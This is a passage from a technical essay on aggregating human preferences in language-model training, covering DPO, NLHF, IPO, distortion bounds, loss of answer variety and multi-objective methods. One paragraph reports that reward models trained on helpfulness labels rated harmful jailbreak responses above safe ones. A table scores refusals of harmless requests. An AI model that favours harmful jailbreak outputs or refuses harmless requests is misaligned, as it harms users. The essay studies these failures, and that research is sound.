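Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A minority needs this information to afford college. Because most votes go against mentioning the grant, training makes the chatbot mention it less, which helps the majority a little and hurts the minority a lot. Mentioning it would be better on average, but a vote between two answers doesn't record how much each voter cares.

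Hidden context does not always change the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, except for some unusual distributions, the Borda order matches the order of average benefit if opinions vary independently and in the same way for every answer. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because opinions vary much more about the grant than about other advice. Answers about the drain might violate it too if some people love the long guide and others hate it, while almost everyone finds the medium answer acceptable.

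The criterion an annotator applied can also be hidden. Annotators chose the more helpful response in one half of a public Anthropic dataset and the more harmless one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful response. A reward model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful response above a safe one for 52% of jailbreaks. The figure was 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness half, but that model could not identify helpful responses. A model trained on both halves, with no indication of the criterion behind each label, scored the harmful response higher for 25% of jailbreaks.

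Their remedy is to predict a range of scores for each response, much like the mean-and-spread model described earlier, and to rank responses by a score near the bottom of that range. The best version reduced the figure from 25% to 13%, while accuracy at recognising helpful responses fell only from 68% to 66%. Ranking this way makes sense when a low score means harm, but applied to length it would merely favour answers that nobody strongly dislikes.

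### What anonymous labels can reveal

A developer could score answers separately for each type of user and aim for the highest average across users. Shirali and colleagues give a technical reason to prefer the average over alternatives such as the score of the worst-off group. Comparisons between answers don't fix the zero point of anyone's scores, so adding the same number to all of a group's scores doesn't change its choices. Suppose group A scores two answers 5 and 2, and an equally large group B scores them 1 and 3. The second answer has the better worst score, 2 against 1. If 10 is added to both of B's scores, the first answer has the better worst score, 5 against 2. The first answer has the higher average in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores (plus a constant) give a ranking that doesn't depend on such shifts.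 They add that unequal weights would need a strong justification.

The average still depends on the unit of each person's scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, more consistent choices imply a larger gap between the scores of two answers, so a careful annotator counts for more than a hurried one, even if both care equally about the answer.

Anonymous comparisons can't identify the answer with the highest average score, however many the developer collects. Suppose 40% of users prefer the guide by 4 points and 60% prefer the one-line answer by 1.5 points. The Bradley–Terry model predicts an almost even vote, although the guide is 0.7 points ahead on average. If every user's preference is reversed, the vote is still almost even, but the one-line answer is ahead on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this limit for annotators who never make mistakes, and Shirali and colleagues extended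 it to any model in which the probability of a choice varies continuously with the score gap.

A little information about annotators helps. If a dataset records which labels came from the same person, a model can learn how strongly one person's choices go together. This distinguishes two firmly opposed camps from a population that is unsure, and makes it possible to estimate how much the score gap $\Delta$ varies across users. With $\bar\Delta$ as the average gap, the share of votes for an answer is approximately

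$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta).$$

DPO in effect uses only the first term. Shirali and colleagues added the second term and tested the result in a small simulation with three groups of users. DPO favoured a compromise between the groups, while the corrected version favoured the same answers as the policy with the highest average score. The correction is approximate and becomes less accurate as users' tastes diverge.

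Exact learning is possible if a member of every user type labels every pair, but the method that achieves it uses very little of the data. Shirali and colleagues constructed a consistent loss, meaning one that finds the best policy given enough data, which uses only the pairs on which all the user types agree. With $\Delta_u$ as the gap for type $u$, the Bradley–Terry model implies

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } A)}{P(\text{all choose } B)} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = \exp\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big),$$

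so unanimous votes reveal the sum of the gaps, and therefore the average. Two people with opposite tastes agree only when one of them chooses out of character, and the person with the weaker preference does this more often. If one prefers the guide by 4 points and the other prefers the one-liner by 1.5, they will agree on the guide about 12 times as often as on the one-liner.

They then prove that changing the loss function can't avoid this waste when there are more than three user types, choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the loss depends on the prompt and responses only through the policy and the reference policy. Under these conditions, any loss that finds the best policy must ignore every pair of responses on which the types disagree. If four types were all indifferent between the two responses in each pair, they would all choose the same response in only one pair in eight on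 average.

In a test with simulated users who preferred long, short or mid-length text, the consistent loss raised a policy's agreement with the average score from 67.4% to 71.7%. But Shirali and colleagues avoided discarding any pairs by redrawing the simulated labels for each pair until all three users agreed. Real annotation would be much less efficient. They suggest a more practical alternative: train a reward model for each user type, average the scores, and use the averages to relabel the data for DPO. This uses every label, but it takes more training and storage, and the developer has to know each annotator's type.

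### Looking for a policy that no other policy beats

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does without scores for single answers. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that reads two responses together and predicts the share of people who prefer each. They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

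This policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to get people to prefer their response. No other policy beats it more than half the time. During training, the policy and an opponent each write a response, and the policy's reward is the predicted chance that its response will be preferred. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the original one, which avoids storing copies of the model from earlier in training.

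In the example with short, medium and long answers, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is to give the short answer every time, because a majority prefers it to each of the others. Adding or removing the long answer doesn't change this, which solves the problem of the third answer. But the 45% of people who like the short answer least always receive it. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove more generally that if there are no ties and the KL penalty is negligible, the equilibrium policy always gives the same answer when a majority prefers it to each of the others, and mixes answers otherwise.

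If no answer beats every other, some majority preferences must form a cycle. This can happen even if each person ranks the answers consistently. A cycle doesn't always lead to mixing, because an answer outside it may beat every answer in it. With only three answers, a cycle always leads to mixing. Suppose users split into three groups.

| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
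|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Short | Medium | Long |
| 35% | Medium | Long | Short |
| 25% | Long | Short | Medium |

The short answer beats the medium one by 65 to 35, the medium answer beats the long one by 75 to 25, and the long answer beats the short one by 60 to 40. No set of scores can match all three majorities. The equilibrium policy gives the short answer 50% of the time, the long answer 30% and the medium answer 20%. Each answer's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. Any answer wins exactly half the time against this mixture.

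Munos and colleagues argue that such mixtures suit a diverse population better than one answer for everybody. The mixtures also change gradually as groups grow or shrink, while a policy that maximises a score can switch abruptly between answers. But a mixture does not match each user with the answer they prefer, so in this example 34.5% of users would get their first choice, compared with 40% if everyone got the short answer.

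It is uncertain whether cycles are common enough to matter. Liu, Long and colleagues found a cycle in about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three answers. They also proved that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, but their proof assumes that people's rankings are independent and largely random. Real tastes have more structure. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles can't occur if everyone has an ideal length and likes answers less the further they are from it. The cycle above depends on the 25% of people who prefer both a full guide and a single line to something in between.

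NLHF is also more complicated to train than DPO because it needs a preference model and responses from an opponent. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a policy that learns by playing against itself. It proves that this method converges but identifies a possible instability, and proposes a more stable version that ties each round of updates to an earlier policy.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, extend the game to several opponents at once. In their main version, the opponents are earlier copies of the policy, which is meant to stop the policy from adapting too closely to one rival. They report an Arena-Hard win rate of 52.3% for their 9-billion-parameter model, compared with 48.0% for INPO, an earlier Nash method, and 45.6% for DPO. A single reward model supplied the preference labels, and its scores can't produce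 cyclic preferences, so the improvement must come from something other than better handling of cycles.

A second version gives each policy its own reward model, which comes closer to representing a population with different tastes. The proof that training reaches an equilibrium doesn't cover this version, because the proof applies only when all the policies share one set of preferences. This version also produces several policies, so a developer who needs one default still has to choose among them.

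### How much average benefit can training lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much users can lose when training relies on comparisons. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means users might get only half the average utility they could have had. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a user prefers $A$ to $B$ with probability $\sigma(k(u_A-u_B))$, where a higher $k$ means people more reliably choose the answer they like better.

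With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}},$$

which is about 1.08 for $k=1$ and 2.5 for $k=5$. The proof uses a case like the Pell Grant. Suppose $k=5$, and 20% of users value one answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 80% value that answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. Every comparison then comes out almost exactly even, so the votes can't single out the special answer, although its average utility is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08. The limit rises with $k$ because people who choose very reliably reveal little about how much they care.

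Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF achieves this limit, with or without a restriction on KL divergence. For RLHF and DPO without the restriction, the worst-case distortion is at least about twice the limit when $k$ is large. With the restriction, it can grow exponentially with $k$. In the example behind the exponential result, nearly all comparisons involve an answer that the reference policy almost never gives. Fitting those comparisons makes the reward model misorder the two answers that the policy can realistically choose between. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the compared answers come from the reference policy, which is closer to common practice. Their results for unrestricted policies also apply to Chatbot Arena's Bradley–Terry rankings.

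A method with a better worst case won't necessarily do better on ordinary data. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion directly using people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. Under NLHF, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.28, so the best fixed mix of coffees for that group would have given it 28% more utility.

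Their own method reduced this to 1.08 by giving different groups different mixes. Given enough data, it meets Gölz and colleagues' limit for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. The data it needs grows only slowly with the number of groups, but a group half the size needs about twice as much. The developer also has to know which groups each user belongs to. This might be available from saved settings or past conversations, but not when an unknown user asks about a drain for the first time.

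### The case for one default

A company that offers an assistant to the public needs a default for users it knows nothing about. Shirali and colleagues argue that one policy for everyone may be preferable where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than personal taste. Average satisfaction is a defensible aim for such a policy. It counts everyone equally and reflects how much they care, so an assistant with this aim would tell students about the Pell Grant.

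A few people with extreme preferences can also outweigh many with mild ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those few could be dangerous. The Borda count is safer in this respect because it tends to give extreme preferences less weight. A developer might also want to give disadvantaged users extra weight. Shirali and colleagues accept this possibility and describe the choice of aggregate as a social and policy question, not a purely technical one.

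The defence of average satisfaction supports standard training only if the training data measure average satisfaction, which anonymous preference pairs generally don't. Ratings would come closer, since a model fitted to them by ordinary regression learns the average rating for each answer. But people use rating scales differently, and anyone who wants more influence can exaggerate. Recording which labels came from the same annotator takes little effort and would at least show where an even vote hides strong disagreement. Without this information, a developer can claim that the default did well in a vote against the other answers in the dataset, but not that it gives users the highest average satisfaction.

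## What happens to the valid answers that are not ranked first?

Valid answers that don't become the default often score only slightly below it, and some judges will have preferred them. How often users still see these answers depends on the score gap, the strength of the KL penalty and how the dataset records disagreement.

### From a small gap to a rare answer

Suppose the reference policy gives two drain answers equally often, and one scores 0.1 higher than the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 52.5% of judges prefer the higher-scoring answer. With $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy makes that answer $e^{0.1/0.05} = e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the other. It therefore gives the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time and the other 12%.

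For any two answers, the policy's odds depend on the judges' odds in this way:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, the policy raises the judges' odds to the 20th power.

The effect is more severe when a prompt has many valid answers. Suppose ten answers start out equally probable and each scores 0.1 lower than the one before. With $\beta = 0.05$, the top answer gets 86% of the probability, the second 12% and the third 1.6%. The tenth appears about once in 76 million responses, although 29% of judges would choose it over the top answer.

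### One label per pair

These figures hold only if the scores reflect how judges divide. If a dataset has one label per pair, that label is the same whether 52% or 100% of judges would have agreed with it, and the preferred answer wins every recorded comparison. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, explain that the Bradley–Terry model can then match the data only with an infinite score gap. The optimal DPO policy therefore gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$.

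The table compares the average DPO loss for a pair with one label and for a pair whose labels are split evenly.

| Score gap in favour of A | Loss, one label for A | Loss, labels split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 5.00 |

When a pair of answers has only one preference label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so no finite gap is best. If the pair had several labels that split evenly, the loss would be lowest when the scores were equal. Some of the information about valid alternatives is therefore lost during labelling, before training starts.

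Collecting a few more labels helps only gradually. If 80% of judges prefer an answer, three labels will all agree about 52% of the time, and five about 33%. A single label also has a one in five chance of favouring the less popular answer, and DPO then pushes the more popular one towards zero.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran a small simulation with three possible answers and one label for each pair. At every penalty strength they tried, DPO ended up always giving the answer that had won both of its comparisons. They point out that when there are many possible responses and few labels, some responses will appear only once or twice and never win. These can include valid answers that lost their only comparison.

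*Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of preferred ones. The rest of the lost probability must go to responses outside the pair, which the judges may never have seen.

Real training is less extreme than the theory. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) confirms that with one label per pair, DPO's exact optimum ignores the reference policy completely. But developers usually stop training long before the model reaches that optimum, and the model's limited capacity also helps keep it from getting there. A language model also can't adjust each prompt's answers independently, so if half the labels favour longer answers and half favour shorter ones, with no pattern in the prompts, a short training run will probably teach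 it little about length. Training a separate reward model offers some protection too, because in practice reward models don't fit the labels perfectly and so never produce infinite reward gaps.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' own remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), the method with a squared loss that came close to BFPO in the safety experiments. For each pair, it sets a finite target for how far training should move the two answers apart:

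$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. Suppose two answers start out equal and one wins every comparison. With $\tau = 1$, IPO gives the winner 62% of the time, while DPO's optimum gives it 100% of the time. If the labels are evenly split, the targets for the two directions cancel and the answers stay equal.

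IPO protects lower-ranked answers only when the penalty is strong. With $\tau = 0.1$, the top answer's share is already 99.3%. Hu and colleagues generated preferences from a policy that gave three answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, then used them to train policies with DPO and IPO at a penalty close to zero. Both trained policies gave the top answer almost every time.

### How similar are models' answers?

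To look for concentration in finished models, Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended queries from Infinity-Chat and sampled 50 responses per query from each of 25 models. An embedding model turned every response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two responses is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the responses are unrelated.

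In 79% of cases, one model's 50 responses to a query had an average similarity above 0.8. Randomly paired responses from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about wealth and self-help.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a vocabulary and a rough length even if they express different ideas. They therefore sorted responses to the same prompt by idea, so that metaphors of time as a river and as a thief counted as different. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8,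 depending on the sorting method.

The 79% figure isn't comparable with these percentages because it counts sets of 50 responses, not pairs. Jiang and colleagues give a figure for pairs from a second test, which used min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. In that test, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8, which is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas. So some excess similarity remains, but less than the comparison with random pairs suggests. The similarity between different models looks much less striking, since its range starts at about the level for pairs with different ideas.

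Sorting responses by content gives clearer evidence of concentration than similarity scores do. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and used a language model to record what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of these 750 responses, and in 90.2% of 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 other models. Many other comparisons appeared, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier, but most were rare. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so these percentages are probably higher than they would be for a typical prompt.

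Neither team measured how varied people's answers would be. The river has been a common metaphor for time since Heraclitus, so human writers might choose it very often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

The two teams also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues favour changes to training, partly because users would then get variety without adjusting any settings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p's failure is weak evidence about other simple remedies, and that evaluations by min-p's own developers give no sign that it increases variety. Schaeffer's team tested five rewordings of the prompt, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the responses more varied by most embedding measures. With the most effective rewordings,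 the most common idea's share of the responses that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and about twice as many responses could not be classified. Prompting seems to reduce the share of the most common answer more reliably than it produces new answers.

### Does preference training cause the concentration?

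Jiang et al. and Schaeffer et al. studied finished models, so their results can't show which stage of training made the answers similar. Jiang et al. suggest that different models may give similar answers because they share training data or were trained on text written by other models. Some repeated patterns do come from training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

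The same paper summarises a study by Liu that does separate the stages. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, preserved variety, and DPO then reduced it. After this training, 40% to 79% of questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, got answers that all had the same meaning. The comparison between stages is good evidence that preference training contributes to the loss of variety. The TruthfulQA figure is harder to interpret, because answers should agree when a question has only one correct answer.

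*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports part of this account. In its experiments, supervised fine-tuning did not inherently make answers less varied. Before fine-tuning, some models gave answers that were more varied than the target data and others gave answers that were less varied. Fine-tuning could bring both closer to the target's level of variety.

One explanation for the difference is that judges prefer familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias and argue that it is a major cause of the loss of variety. They connect it to findings in cognitive psychology and report confirming it in preference datasets. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes the evidence as showing that judges tend to favour responses to which an untuned model assigns higher probability, even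 when the alternatives are equally correct. It adds that more labels would not remove this bias, because a reward model that predicts the judges perfectly will reproduce it.

A simple calculation shows how a slight preference of this kind could matter. Suppose familiarity adds $\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ to each response's score. The best policy is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;\exp\!\big(r_{\text{quality}}(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

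where $r_{\text{quality}}$ is the part of the score that has nothing to do with familiarity. Take two equally good answers, one of which the reference policy gives twice as often as the other. With $\alpha = 0.1$, only about 52% of judges prefer the familiar answer. With $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 3, so the policy gives the familiar answer eight times as often instead of twice as often. In this case the valid answer in second place loses out even though judges who ignored familiarity would have no preference between the two.

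Replacing human judges with language models may not help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research in which model judges favoured text they could easily predict, regardless of who wrote it. It also reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes which text it prefers as a judge. If so, models may already prefer predictable text before any preference training.

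### Training that accepts several answers

The most direct way to keep a close second is to record how close it was. A soft label replaces a single winner with the share of votes, $q$, that went to answer $A$. With $g$ as the gap between the two scores, the loss becomes

$$-q\log\sigma(g)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-g),$$

which is lowest at $g = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. A 60–40 vote gives a gap of 0.41, and an even vote gives no gap. As the reward models trained on every MultiPref and HelpSteer2 vote showed, though, using all the votes can weaken deserved preferences along with undeserved ones.

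Developers can also let judges declare a tie. In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model to include ties:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}},$$

with the same formula for $B$, and a tie taking up the remaining probability. The constant $\theta$ is at least 1, and higher values make ties more common. If $\theta = 3$ and the two scores are equal, each answer wins 25% of the time and judges call a tie the other 50%. If $A$ scores two points higher, the chance of a tie falls to 25%. A recorded tie therefore pulls the scores together, which the margin method of Padmakumar and colleagues could not do. But a tie button captures only judges who are individually undecided. When half of them firmly prefer the guide and half the one-liner, nobody presses it.

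Hu and colleagues designed a loss, TYPO, that aims to match the policy's odds to the judges' odds:

$$\log\!\left(1+\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

In the simulation where DPO and IPO settled on one answer, TYPO came close to the original shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. Its KL term takes its arguments in the opposite order from the usual penalty, so it grows without limit as the probability of any answer the reference policy gives falls to zero. Even when two answers start out equally likely and the only label favours one of them, $\lambda = 1$ leaves the other with a probability of 25%. However, the term protects bad answers as well as valid ones.

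Other methods compare sets of answers. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *REFA*, score several responses to each prompt and put those above the average score in a preferred set, $Y^+$, and the rest in a rejected set, $Y^-$. The main loss is

$$\log\!\left(1+\gamma\,\frac{S^-}{S^+}\right),$$

where $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the totals of $e^{s(y)}$ over the preferred and rejected sets, $s(y)$ is the per-token score that SimPO uses, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the rejected set. No preferred response has to beat another. However, the loss doesn't make them equally common either. Its derivative with respect to each preferred response's $s(y)$ is proportional to $e^{s(y)}$, so the response that the policy already finds most natural gets the strongest push.

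REFA still uses a scalar score to split answers into preferred and rejected sets. If the score for a drain answer is the sum of its grades, the guide and the one-liner have 19 points, the medium answer 18 and the caustic-cleaner tip 20. The average is 19, so REFA prefers only the tip and rejects all three valid answers. If the score is usefulness multiplied by safety, as in OpenAI's safe-completion training, the guide and the medium answer are both above average. They no longer compete with each other, but training makes the one-liner less likely, along with the tip.

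REFA also has a term that discourages short responses. Gupta and colleagues found that longer responses tend to be more predictable per token, so a model can lower a rejected response's score by cutting it short. To prevent this, they penalise a model for ending a response before it reaches the length of the longest one for that prompt. The penalty may protect the training signal, but it suits a prompt poorly when one line is a valid answer. They offer other versions of the term for developers who want shorter responses or a fixed token budget.

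In the experiments with freshly sampled responses, a reward model scored five candidates per prompt, and the best two and worst two formed the sets. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The InfoNCA variant trains the policy to give each response a share that rises with its score, and the 1-vs-k variant sets one preferred response against the others.

| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
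|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.8% | 40.3% |
| IPO | 20.3% | 35.6% |
| SimPO | 32.1% | 44.7% |
| REFA, InfoNCA variant | 30.2% | 42.8% |
| REFA, 1-vs-k variant | 33.1% | 49.6% |
| REFA, main version | 32.5% | 49.7% |

REFA did well, but accepting two good answers instead of one made almost no difference. IPO and the InfoNCA variant, the two methods that limit how far the model concentrates on the top-ranked answer, did worse than the main version of REFA on both models. This is to be expected, because the benchmark scores only one response to each prompt, so a good second answer earns no credit. Gupta and colleagues' main results cover win rates and response lengths but not variety, so they don't show whether REFA keeps more valid answers in use.

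Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), introduced by Lanchantin and colleagues in 2025, changes how preference pairs are chosen rather than the loss. From a pool of responses to one prompt, it picks a rare, high-quality response as the preferred one and a common, low-quality response as the rejected one. Song describes it as a filter that preserves good but rare responses, and lists related methods that give unique answers more weight or directly reward novelty and surprise. If the policy nearly always writes a long guide to the drain, a good one-line answer would be a likely choice for the preferred response. The quality threshold has to be reliable, since some answers are rare because they are bad, but reward models are least reliable on open-ended prompts.

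### When one good answer is enough

Someone who asks once about a blocked drain needs one good answer, and random variety doesn't help them, as the length penalty example showed. Concentrating probability on fewer answers can also keep out poor ones. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites findings that deliberately improbable text is often defective, and that making sampling more random adds more incoherence than novelty.

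Variety matters more when the same person asks again. If a policy gives the guide 88% of the time and the one-liner 12%, a user who wants the one-liner will need about eight attempts on average. Someone who asks for a new story or product name each week may get much the same one every time.

Losing the lower-ranked answers also matters when many people ask for something that is less valuable if everyone has the same one, such as a story, a slogan or a cover letter. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites an experiment in which help from AI could raise the ratings of individual stories but also made the stories more alike, so each writer could benefit while readers had less to choose from. A preference label on a single pair can't measure this loss of variety, which appears only across many responses.

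Concentration can slow later training as well, because GRPO learns very little from a group of nearly identical answers.

The model can usually still produce the less common answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested models on simple questions with many possible answers. When asked plainly for all the answers, up to a limit of 100, Llama 8B covered 92.4% of them and GPT-4o covered 92.8%. Zhang and colleagues' verbalised sampling, which asks for several responses together with their probabilities, did no better in this test, covering 89.3% and 77.6% with its original prompt. But users have to know that other answers exist before they can ask for them, and someone who always receives the long guide may never learn that one line would have been enough.

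## Do methods that keep the qualities separate give better answers?

A user who always gets the long guide might do better with a model that can shift its balance between usefulness, safety and brevity. To build one, developers have to keep the qualities separate for longer, in different datasets, reward models or policies. This extra work is worthwhile only if training on one score handles some of the qualities badly. Most evaluations can't show whether it does, because they report only an overall win rate.

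### One score, five qualities

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) evaluated single-score methods on each quality separately. They compared PPO and DPO with two relatives of DPO. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single responses marked as good or bad rather than from pairs. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) trains the model to imitate preferred responses while raising their odds relative to rejected ones, and it needs no reference policy. All four started from the same version of LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023, and used the same mix of general and safety preferences. A fifth method, best-of-16, leaves the starting model unchanged, samples 16 responses and keeps the one that PPO's reward model scores highest.

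A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged each response against a reference answer. For factuality and conciseness, the table shows how often the judge rated the response at least as good as the reference. The safety score covers harmful content, compliance with harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. Proactivity measures whether the model offers guidance or an alternative when it turns down a harmful request. Diversity runs from 0 to 1 and averages three measures of how much 16 responses to the same prompt differ. None of the prompts came from the training datasets.

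| Method | Factuality | Conciseness | Safety | Proactivity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 60.5% | 48.7% | 60.2% | 9.9% | 0.54 |
| Best-of-16 | 62.6% | 33.5% | 68.9% | 20.2% | 0.53 |
| PPO | 58.9% | 56.1% | 86.2% | 46.1% | 0.54 |
| DPO | 66.2% | 25.6% | 91.7% | 63.2% | 0.52 |
| KTO | 66.9% | 31.9% | 80.3% | 36.8% | 0.50 |
| ORPO | 62.1% | 44.1% | 71.2% | 22.7% | 0.56 |

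No method did best on everything. DPO was the safest and most proactive but the least concise, and PPO was the only method that made answers more concise. Best-of-16 made them less concise, although it used the same reward model as PPO. So even with the same score, the choice of algorithm changes the balance between qualities, without anyone setting weights for them. Some of the differences may come from the settings, since Janiak and colleagues followed an existing recipe for PPO and tuned only its KL penalty. DPO's and KTO's lead on factuality may also be partly due to length, because the definition of factuality includes completeness.

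The judge was much better at assessing some qualities than others. Three human annotators checked answers from four other models, deciding whether each was at least as good as the reference. The judge's ratings matched theirs 98.4% of the time for safety, 84.8% for proactivity and 77.6% for factuality, but only 63.2% for conciseness. Guessing between the two options could achieve about 50%. GPT-4o and the Llama judge agreed about conciseness only 53% of the time on one set of answers and 47% on another. The 30-point gap between PPO and DPO is probably too large to be an artefact of the judge, but the gap of under five points between ORPO and the starting model could be.

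Janiak and colleagues describe the trade-offs as consistent across the two model families they tested, but the safety ranking of DPO and KTO reversed between them. LLaMA-7B complied with 11.0% of harmful requests in one test set after training with DPO and 28.6% after training with KTO. For Qwen2, the figures were 42.4% with DPO and 16.9% with KTO. The experiments give good evidence that one overall score can hide large differences between qualities, but the reversal makes them weak evidence about which algorithm a developer should choose.

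### A separate policy for every balance

The most direct way to control the balance is to choose a weight for each quality, train a policy on the weighted sum, and repeat this for every other balance someone might want. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) adapted this approach to DPO in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), needs preference pairs for one quality and a reward model for each of the others. Suppose the pairs show which response is more useful, a reward model $r_B$ scores brevity, and the weights for usefulness and brevity are $w_U$ and $w_B$.

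1. By the same algebra as in DPO, the best policy for the combined score satisfies $w_U r_U + w_B r_B = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \beta\log Z$.
2. Solve this for the usefulness score $r_U$ and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula for the usefulness labels. The term with $Z$ cancels, as before.
3. Write $D$ for the change in the log-probability of the more useful response, relative to the reference policy, minus the same change for the less useful one. The loss for a pair is

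$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_U}\,D-\frac{w_B}{w_U}\big(r_B(y_w)-r_B(y_l)\big)\right).$$

Suppose the labels imply that the guide is 2 points more useful than the one-liner, the brevity model scores it 1 point lower, and the weights are equal. The combined gap should be $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. When $\beta D$ reaches 0.5, the expression inside $\sigma$ equals $0.5/0.5 + 1 = 2$. This matches the gap implied by the usefulness labels, so training stops there. Ordinary DPO on the same labels would continue until $\beta D$ reached 2.

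Zhou and colleagues report that MODPO matched or outperformed existing methods while using a third of the computation of reinforcement learning on weighted sums. However, each new balance requires training and storing another model. MODPO also still optimises a weighted sum, so no choice of weights would make it rank the medium drain answer first.

Rewarded soups, which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, need less training. A developer trains one policy per quality from the same starting model, then averages their parameters in whatever proportions a user wants. Two training runs are enough to offer any balance between two qualities. However, Lee and colleagues point out that no training step optimises the intermediate balances. The method relies on averaged parameters producing averaged behaviour, which is not guaranteed. A later variant, Bone Soups, trains each policy on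 an uneven mixture of rewards instead of a single reward. Multi-objective decoding averages the policies' next-word predictions instead of their parameters, but has to run every policy at each step.

### When two qualities pull in opposite directions

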